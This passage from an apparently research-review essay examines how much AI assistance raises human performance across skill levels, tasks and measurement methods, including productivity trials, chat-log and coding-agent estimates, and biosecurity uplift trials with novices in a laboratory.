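Comparing treated and untreated agents within each fifth would remove this problem. The published regression adjusts for each agent's usual rating and for each day, but lists no separate trend for each fifth. Its estimates are also close to the simple before-and-after changes among agents who had the assistant.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Rating before | Rating during the trial | Change | Estimated effect of the offer |
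|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The speed results are less prone to this problem because the agents were sorted into fifths by ratings, not speed. Total chat time fell by about 6% for the weakest agents and did not clearly change for the strongest, which supports the claim.

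Ni and colleagues also argue that the assistant harmed the best agents by disrupting their routines. Agents handle two or three chats at once. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent more time in their other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, since these agents used the suggestions less than half as often as the weakest agents. The researchers also found no evidence that the best agents received worse suggestions.

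The evidence for this harm is mixed. The best agents' customers became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days, but the difference from the weakest agents' customers has a standard error of 0.8 points. The difference was clear for returns within ten minutes. The idea is worth testing properly, by having strong agents handle either one chat at a time or several.

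### Experiments in which stronger users gained more

A trial in Kenya found the opposite of the usual pattern. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops, from May 2023. Half could use WhatsApp to get help from a business adviser built on GPT-4, a model from March 2023. The other half received a business guide, which almost nobody mentioned using. The owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys over the next two months.

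The adviser had no clear effect on average. But with it, owners whose businesses had been performing below the median earned about 8% less, and those above the median earned about 15% more. The gain is uncertain, since its 95% interval just includes zero. The difference between the halves, 0.27 SD, would arise by chance about once in 80 trials, and the researchers had planned this comparison in advance. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports similar results, with a loss of nearly 10% for the lower half and a difference of more than 0.20 SD.

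Neither of the problems at Alibaba explains this result. Otis and colleagues compared owners with and without AI within each half, so regression to the mean cancels out. Use was also similar, with 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asking the adviser at least one question.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. A machine-learning model trained on the questions couldn't predict which group an owner belonged to. But the groups followed different advice. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising. About 51% of those with AI mentioned doing so, compared with 39% of similar owners without it. Stronger owners picked out more specific ideas, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the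 crucial skill was telling useful advice from less useful advice and knowing how to act on it.

This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because it comes from exploring the owners' messages and survey answers afterwards. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead suggested that the gap arose because weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. The trial was also short. Price cuts and advertising cost money immediately, but any new customers may take more than two months to arrive. And 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

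Skilled staff also gained more in a telemarketing experiment reported in *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024). An AI system that predates ChatGPT handled the repetitive first step of finding interested customers, and staff then tried to make the sale. On average, staff answered customers' questions more creatively and sold more, but the gains were much larger for skilled staff. The AI gave staff more conversations with serious customers but no help with the selling itself, and skilled staff made better use of those conversations. Less skilled staff improved their sales scripts little and reported more negative feelings about the work.

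In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python or game theory, and gave two-thirds of them GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to use while they studied. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students from higher-ranked universities and those who already knew more tended to gain more from the AI. They were also more likely to try a problem before asking it, or to check its answers. Students who copied its answers gained little.

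The title of that study overstates its findings. How students used the AI accounted for 14% to 19% of the link between background and exam score in game theory, and about 31% in Python, so most of the link remained unexplained. The researchers also did not assign the ways of using AI at random, and students who check answers may learn more with any study aid. Still, the result shows that the choice of outcome matters. Copying helps students finish an assignment but prepares them poorly for an exam, so the same students could gain most on assignments and least on exams.

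Results also differ among the studies of programmers that Cruces and colleagues list. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. In data on more than 160,000 developers, the gains were instead mainly among experienced ones. The experiments are better evidence of causation, because developers in the larger dataset chose whether to use AI.

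### Ability alone and ability with AI

These disagreements are easier to understand if each person has two abilities, one when working alone and one when working with AI. Uplift is the difference between them. If r is the correlation between the two abilities, then for each extra point of ability alone:

Expected change in uplift = r × (SD of ability with AI ÷ SD of ability alone) − 1

Suppose ability alone and ability with AI each have an SD of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.7. Someone who scores 10 points below average alone should score 7 below average with AI, so they gain 3 points more than the average person. If the correlation is imperfect and AI doesn't widen the spread of results, the weakest people will gain most on average, even if AI isn't especially suited to helping them. Stronger people gain more only if AI widens the spread enough to outweigh the imperfect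 correlation, as it seems to have done in Kenya.

Noise in the test of unaided ability makes r look smaller than it is, which exaggerates how much more weaker users gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) address this by estimating people's ability alone, their ability with AI, and the difficulty of each question together. They used data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with models from 2024. Ability with AI was distinct from ability alone. People who were better at seeing things from another person's point of view did better with AI, but no better by themselves. A plausible reason is that a good request has to include information the AI lacks.

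Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reached a similar conclusion from a randomised trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject. Skill at getting answers from AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from using it, while grades and earlier knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse. This partly conflicts with Yi and colleagues, who found that earlier knowledge mattered. Skill with AI is also harder to use as a predictor than education. If researchers judge it by watching people use AI during the trial, nobody in the comparison group has a score, and the people who score well may be those for whom the session went well. To predict which staff would gain, an employer would need a test they could take beforehand.

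People using an AI system can do much worse than the system does alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Participants used either one of three 2024 models or any source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the group who chose their own sources.

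In this experiment, the users with the least medical knowledge gained nothing measurable, even though the assistant had far more medical knowledge than they did. A large gap between a person's knowledge and the AI's doesn't guarantee a large benefit. To benefit, the person has to describe the problem fully and then recognise the right answer among several suggestions. The experiment used written scenarios, so participants may have behaved differently from people who are ill and can describe their own symptoms.

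*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays. The AI was an image classifier that gave the probability of each condition, not a language model. Its effect varied widely between radiologists, but years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain. The less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either. A hospital would therefore have had little reason to expect better results from giving the tool only to junior radiologists than from giving it to everyone. The AI's errors mattered more than these differences between radiologists, because wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

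### What reconciles the results

The results conflict less when compared by the kind of help the AI gives. When people can hand in the AI's work almost unchanged, everyone's result moves towards what the AI would achieve alone. If the AI's draft is worth 7 out of 10, someone who would have scored 4 gains three points by submitting it, while someone who would have scored 8 loses a point unless they improve it. Answering routine customer questions and writing business emails are close to this case, and weaker workers gained more on these tasks. A test with a low maximum score makes this difference look larger, because strong workers have no room to show a gain.

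Advice works differently, because the user has to choose what to follow. In a hypothetical example, a business adviser makes ten suggestions. Each good one raises profit by 1% and each bad one lowers it by 1%. A novice follows all ten, while an expert follows 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

| Good suggestions out of ten | Novice's change in profit | Expert's change in profit |
|---|---|---|
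| 4 | −2% | +2% |
| 9 | +8% | +7% |

With the weaker adviser, the same suggestions harm the novice and help the expert, much as in Kenya. With the better adviser, the novice gains slightly more than the expert, because the expert's caution now loses more from rejecting good suggestions than it gains from rejecting bad ones. So even if the Kenyan result was right for GPT-4, it may not hold for a model that gives better advice. The expert would still gain more on problems where the newer model makes many mistakes.

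How an employer builds AI into the work can also change who gains. The telemarketing system took over the easy part of the job and left the hard part to people, which favoured skilled staff. Alibaba's assistant helped at the start of a chat, where new agents may struggle most, but it may have disrupted how the best agents handled several customers at once. Anand and Idan found that giving people maps of the main concepts made their results with AI less unequal. An employer may therefore be able to reduce the differences between users by changing the process around the tool, without first predicting who will gain.

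These explanations fit the results, but researchers mostly proposed them after seeing those results, and the experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters most. A direct test would randomly assign workers of known skill to receive either finished drafts or advice to choose from, both from the same AI. If the explanation above is right, weaker workers should gain more from the drafts and stronger workers more from the advice.

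The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Weaker workers gained more with GPT-3 from 2020, Qwen models from 2023 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of AI. But these were all assistants that helped with short pieces of writing, not 2026 systems that can work for hours on their own. The Kenyan, medical and telemarketing results also come from older systems. METR's fixed-task pilot used 2026 models, but it estimated only their average advantage, not how that advantage varied with skill.

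Better models could change the pattern in either direction. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as AI improves. An agent that reliably finishes whole tasks should be most helpful to people who could not have done those tasks themselves. But once everyone can get tasks done, choosing worthwhile tasks and noticing when the agent has failed will matter more, and experienced people may be better at both.

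## How uplift varies across tasks

The same person can gain from AI on one task and lose from it on another. Workers often choose their tasks, and they choose differently once AI has made some of them quicker. Drug trials have no direct counterpart to this choice, because patients don't choose their illness and the release of a better drug doesn't change which illness they have. The closest medical case may be a painkiller for a bad knee. A patient who takes it may walk twice as far but report as much pain as before, so a trial that recorded only pain would miss the benefit.

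Researchers who measure the benefit of AI have to decide which tasks to test, and whether to count the work people did before they had AI or the work they do now.

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the best-known experiment on differences between tasks, which took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Each of the 758 consultants who took part did a practice task unaided, then worked under one of three randomly assigned conditions: without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training course on how to use it.

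About half the consultants worked on 18 small tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such tasks well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without AI and worked 25% faster. Graders scored their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

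The other consultants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time | Coherence score out of 10 |
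|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

AI helped the consultants work faster but made them wrong more often. It also made their recommendations more persuasive to graders who didn't know the right answer, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the work by its speed and polish would have concluded that AI improved it. Training seems to have made errors more common, though the difference between the AI groups with and without training could be due to chance (P = 0.08).

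The researchers call this pattern a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of what the AI does well. The experiment shows that tasks outside the frontier existed for GPT-4, but not how common they were, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on each side and only one lay outside. A consulting firm could not tell from the results whether tasks like the brand question made up 2% of its work or 40%.

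The study also reports that the weaker half of consultants gained more than the stronger half on the shoe tasks. This is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares scores on the practice task with later scores among people who all had AI, so regression to the mean could explain part of the difference.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the brand question doesn't show what current models get wrong. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested later models with consultants, data analysts and managers. AI raised their earnings, including bonuses for good work, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Quality rose by 0.82 points on a seven-point scale for ordinary tasks and by 0.27 points for "agentic" tasks, which involve working with other software tools. The 0.27-point gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gains (P = 0.11), but neither kind of task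 showed a loss like the one GPT-4 caused on the brand question.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that by July 2026, AI had passed documented expert performance on a broad range of short, well-specified tasks. People were still more reliable over long projects and better at judging how likely they were to be right. AI therefore probably does harm on fewer short tasks than before. Users may find errors in long projects harder to catch, because there is more work to check.

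### Three measures of uplift

People spend their time differently once they have an AI system, so METR distinguishes three measures, each a ratio of results with AI to results without it.

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster a person could do the work they did before they had AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. This includes present work that they still do by hand.
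- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable their output is, after they have changed what they work on.

Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of times a person does it before and after getting AI. The function u gives the value of a set of completed tasks. Adding up over all kinds of task:

Uplift on old tasks = Σ(t₀ × x₀) ÷ Σ(t₁ × x₀)

Uplift on new tasks = Σ(t₀ × x₁) ÷ Σ(t₁ × x₁)

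Uplift in value = u(x₁) ÷ u(x₀)

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and making code changes. Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they finish four documents and eight code changes.

The old tasks, four documents and four code changes, took eight hours without AI and would now take six with it, an uplift of 33% (8 ÷ 6). The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that value equals √(documents × code changes), so a day with only one kind of output is worth nothing. Under this assumption, value rises from √16 to √32, or 41%.

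In a stronger version, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a code change in a day, and now finishes four of each.

| Effect of AI on code changes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Five times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The three figures in each row describe the same engineer on the same day, so two studies could report uplifts of 67% and 200% without either being wrong.

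### Why new tasks usually show the largest uplift

The order in the table follows from the engineer's choices. With AI that doubles the speed of code changes, the work that used to fill an eight-hour day takes six hours. The engineer could use the full eight hours to do a third more of everything, which would raise value by a third. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least as much to them, so uplift in value can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

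The same reasoning gives an upper limit. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in eight hours. They chose four documents and four code changes instead, so that mix must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. Uplift in value therefore can't exceed 50%.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the conditions for this to hold. The person must divide a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each one. Doing twice as much of every task must also be worth twice as much. Economists have long applied the same argument to the cost of living, where shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

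This order may not hold when users are mistaken about how much AI helps. Suppose the engineer thinks AI doubles the speed of code changes, but each one takes 1.2 hours with AI instead of one. The engineer shifts time towards code and finishes two documents and five code changes a day. The old tasks would now take 8.8 hours instead of eight, a loss of 9%. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken seven without AI, a loss of 12.5%. Value falls from √16 to √10, or 21%. This is a larger loss than either time measure gives, because the engineer has moved time to the work that AI slows down.

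This is a realistic danger, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR notes that people may also spend time on AI tasks to learn the tool or because their employer rewards it. In either case, their new mix of work doesn't produce the most value today.

### Tasks people do only because AI made them cheap

Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who used to buy no gold now spends 1% of their income on it. The same purchases would have cost almost twice as much at the old price, so their income seems to have nearly doubled, although they have only replaced some steel and bronze with gold.

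METR calls the equivalent in AI use "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app on the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months. They argue that this author's productivity had not risen enormously, because the author had built no such apps before, which was evidence that the apps weren't worth the effort.

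By that argument, a task is worth at most the time it would have taken before. The limit is tight for a task that used to take an hour, loose for one that used to take a year, and nonexistent for one that was impossible without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants whether they could have done their own part of a task without AI, to the same standard and with the same other resources. They answered no for 151 of 455 tasks, or 33%. Those 151 tasks came from 27 of the 56 participants, so a few heavy users don't explain the result.

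*Atria Dawn* concludes that counting only hours saved understates what AI changed, while METR is concerned that counting hours overstates it. Either can be right, depending on what the additional tasks are worth, which can't be determined from hours or from a yes-or-no question about feasibility. In METR's survey, technical workers reported a median speedup of three times but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times, which suggests that the difference between speed and value is large.

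### Estimates from chat logs

AI companies can try to estimate uplift without running a trial by using their records of the millions of tasks people have done with their systems. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) had Anthropic's Claude estimate how long the task in each of 100,000 Claude conversations took, and how long a professional would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The estimated saving was 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images.

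Claude's time estimates are somewhat informative. On 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones. Its estimates also couldn't account for time users spent checking or repairing the work after the conversation ended.

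To extend the result to the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by its share of American wages and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the logs. They calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year if everyone adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years.

METR puts the total at roughly 17% and reconstructs it in one line. Claude is in regular use for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and makes that work five times faster:

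0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

This formula assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. Cunningham shows how much depends on that assumption. If AI makes a share s of a person's work β times faster, then

Output with AI ÷ output without = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, but the ratio approaches β^s as ε approaches 1. The table applies the formula to AI that makes 10% of a person's work five times faster.

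| How easily tasks replace one another | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if it is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| With difficulty (ε = 0.5) | 12% | 26% |
| Time shares stay the same (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily (ε = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

When people can easily substitute one task for another, they spend more time on the tasks that AI speeds up. If such a task takes up 10% of the day once people have AI, it must have taken up much less before, so speeding it up adds little overall. Chat logs show only what people do once they have AI, so researchers need a separate source for how people spent their time before.

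METR thinks this O*NET-based estimate is probably too high, because each O*NET task is a group of different tasks. For example, one covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and letters. METR would normally expect an estimate based on O*NET to be too low, as uplift on old tasks is, because O*NET describes jobs independently of AI.

Suppose an office worker used to spend nine hours a week on difficult reports that AI can't speed up and one hour on summaries that it makes five times faster. The worker asks Claude only for summaries, so the logs contain only summaries. If researchers apply the fivefold speedup to the whole group of tasks, they will estimate that the ten hours of work would shrink to two, when it would actually shrink to 9.2. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues later tried different values of ε in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, but METR points out that they still gave every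 task in a group the same speedup.

METR argues convincingly for the direction of this error but has no data on its size. Other errors run the opposite way, because Tamkin and McCrory counted every unobserved task as having no gain and assumed that models would not improve for ten years. The 17% could therefore be too high or too low.

### Estimates from coding agents

Records of coding agents contain more detail about the finished work. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time staff actually spent, depending on the person.

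METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. When staff estimated the speedup themselves, their estimates were all lower than the judge's. In a check of eight code changes, one person said they would not have made about half of them without AI. Those changes accounted for 47% of the estimated time.

The sessions also leave out everything people did without the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold speedup and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher also spent four hours on each before AI, the uplift on old tasks is only 1.6 times, because the coding would now take one hour but the meetings would still take four.

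The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It estimated how long each person's contributions would have taken without AI and added up the estimates for each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the totals only as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

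The rise in the share of days above 24 hours is more trustworthy than the share itself, because a judge that consistently overestimates will put too many days above 24 hours in both years. Epoch AI used three AI judges, and for a typical code change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI's margins of error also treat each person's days as independent. The 8% comes from 844 days, about 20 per person, and a few very productive people could account for many of the longest days.

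Thomas Kwa of METR starts from the amount of output instead of the time it would have taken. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If half of a researcher's time went on coding before AI, and time shares stay the same, then

Uplift in value = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes for other values of ε between 0.5 and 2. If code and other research can't easily replace each other, coding must have become much faster to produce eight times as much code, which frees time for other research. If they can easily replace each other, researchers must have moved time into coding, so the speedup behind the extra code was smaller.

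The estimate is more sensitive to how much of the eightfold increase in code is useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If half the code that Anthropic's contributors now merge is padding of this kind, useful output has risen only fourfold and the uplift falls to 4^0.5, or 2. Kwa also notes that researchers may write code that adds little, partly because doing so with AI is fun. If coding took only 30% of researchers' time before AI, eight times as much code implies an uplift of 1.9. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, so it could understate the uplift. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

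### Choosing tasks for a study

In a trial, researchers don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, but the result still depends on where the tasks come from.

| Source of tasks | Question the study answers |
|---|---|
| Random draws from work done before AI | How much faster would people do their old work? |
| Random draws from work done with AI available | How much longer would their present work take without it? |
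| A fixed set for everyone | How do models or users compare on these tasks? |
| Tasks that users put forward | How much does AI help with work people are willing to do either way? |

To draw tasks at random, researchers need a full list of a person's work, such as the entries in a company's issue tracker. The result describes uplift on work from the period the list covers, whether that is 2021 or 2026. If every task is equally likely to be drawn, a ten-minute fix counts as much as a ten-hour project. Researchers who want the effect on a whole working week should make each task's chance of selection proportional to its expected length.

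A fixed set of tasks lets researchers give many people identical work and repeat the test with each new model, but the results apply to other work only if the tasks resemble it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. Differences in tasks are one possible reason for the gap, and people may also use the tool less often at work than in a laboratory. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the two kinds of experiment as complementary, because laboratories are better for isolating how AI helps and workplaces show how people behave in their jobs.

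Tasks that users submit are real and easy to collect, but they leave out any that users won't risk having to do without AI. In METR's study, 30% to 50% of developers withheld tasks for this reason.

None of these methods measures uplift in value, because each one fixes the task before the user learns whether they will have AI. To measure value, researchers could randomly assign whole weeks to AI or no AI, let people choose their own work, and have someone grade the week's output without knowing the condition. Cunningham suggests less demanding ways to study the choice of tasks. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or add an artificial delay to each task and see which ones people drop.

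### Users and tasks are both samples

Researchers usually treat the people in a trial as a sample from a larger population, but they often treat the tasks as fixed. The resulting margin of error is right for those tasks but too narrow for conclusions about other tasks.

If everyone in a trial does the same tasks, and both the people and the tasks are random samples, then

Variance of the average effect = V(users) ÷ number of users + V(tasks) ÷ number of tasks + chance

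V(users) and V(tasks) are the variances of the true effect between users and between tasks. Suppose both correspond to an SD of 0.2 on the log scale, and log times have an SD of 0.6. Each trial in the table collects 400 results, half with AI and half without.

| Design | Standard error from chance alone | Standard error for other users and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 users, one task | 0.06 | 0.21 |
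| One user, 400 tasks | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 20 users, the same 20 tasks | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Adding users can't make up for having only one task. Even if 400 people did one task and AI made no difference to their average time, AI could still cut the average time across tasks by a third or increase it by half. The 373 consultants who answered the brand question give a precise estimate of GPT-4's effect on that question, but almost no information about its effect on others. The 18 shoe tasks are better evidence of the effect across tasks, but they all concerned one product, so they probably resemble each other more than 18 random pieces of consulting work would.

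The developers in METR's late-2025 study brought their own tasks, so differences between tasks averaged out over more than 800 tasks, while differences between users averaged out over only 57 people. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the study can't separate real differences in uplift between individual tasks from chance. To do that, several people have to do the same task with AI and several without it. A good compromise is to draw about 20 tasks at random from the real work of the people the study is meant to describe, give everyone all of them, and toss a coin for each person and task to decide whether that person gets AI.

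## Uplift studies of dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies also run uplift studies to test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Such harm is rare, and testing whether people can cause it would be unethical, so researchers measure success on harmless substitute tasks. The average user's gain also matters less than in a productivity trial, because a few people who gain a great deal could cause a disaster even if everyone else gains nothing.

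### Substitute tasks

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a novice who completes a harmless laboratory procedure has shown one skill that building a weapon might require, but not the ability to equip a laboratory or complete a whole project.

Medical researchers face the same problem and often measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes takes too long. Doctors trust this substitute because large trials have linked lower pressure to fewer strokes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends similarly checking whether success on a substitute task predicts success on the real one. For weapons, these checks can only be partial because nobody can run the real task. The framework also recommends testing people alone, the model alone and the two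 together, to show whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer.

Even a good substitute task for one step gives little idea of how much AI helps with a whole project. Suppose a project has three independent steps, and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If AI raises the chance to 50% at every step, overall success nearly doubles to 12.5%. If it does so at only one step, overall success rises to 8%.

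### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind took place from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the stages of making a virus. Researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

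The main outcome was completing all three core tasks within the eight weeks. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures, which kept the randomised groups intact. METR could not do the same for tasks that developers abandoned, because those tasks had no completion time.

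Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Success with models | Success with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was for growing cells (P = 0.059), which people with the models also managed about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with the models and 63% without them (P = 0.025). This is moderate evidence of a benefit, because it is one of several secondary comparisons and Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing.

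When the tasks were divided into 22 smaller steps, the group with the models did better on 21 of them. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task also counts as having succeeded at every earlier one. An analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped.

### What the trial could exclude

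Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial still rules out the 15-percentage-point gain in success that forecasters expected, but not a rise from 6% to 12%. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 points lower with the models to 7 points higher. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without the models.

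To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. The upper limit applies to the average novice, so it doesn't rule out larger gains for some individuals.

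The researchers tested whether reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with language models affected how much people gained on the cell-growing task, and found no clear difference. But 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the biology experience scale, so the trial had little chance of showing whether experienced people gain more. As in productivity trials, comparing subgroups also requires far more people than comparing averages.

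### Hands-on skill or wrong advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, but they hardly helped novices finish the work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People with access to the models considered them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while people without access increasingly believed that models would have helped.

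In November 2026, a team from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND proposed that the models themselves were part of the reason novices had not benefited from using them in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the team examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Participants could do the first step of that task, choosing the right materials from a list, entirely on a computer.

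The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested both correct and incorrect items and then used the incorrect ones. The team therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage reached in the group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
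| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

The completion rate was 21% on the original count (12 of the 56 people with the right materials) and 41% on the new count (12 of the 29 with a workable plan). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice and performed badly on poorly written prompts. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes.

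The reanalysis shows that many people failed before their laboratory skill could matter, but not that 41% of them would have finished if they had had a good plan. People who worked out the right plan despite bad advice were probably more careful or more able, and may have been better at the practical work. Even in this group, 17 of 29 failed, so practical skill was a serious barrier. The counts cover only people with the models. To explain why the two groups did about equally well, researchers would need the same counts for people who had only the internet.

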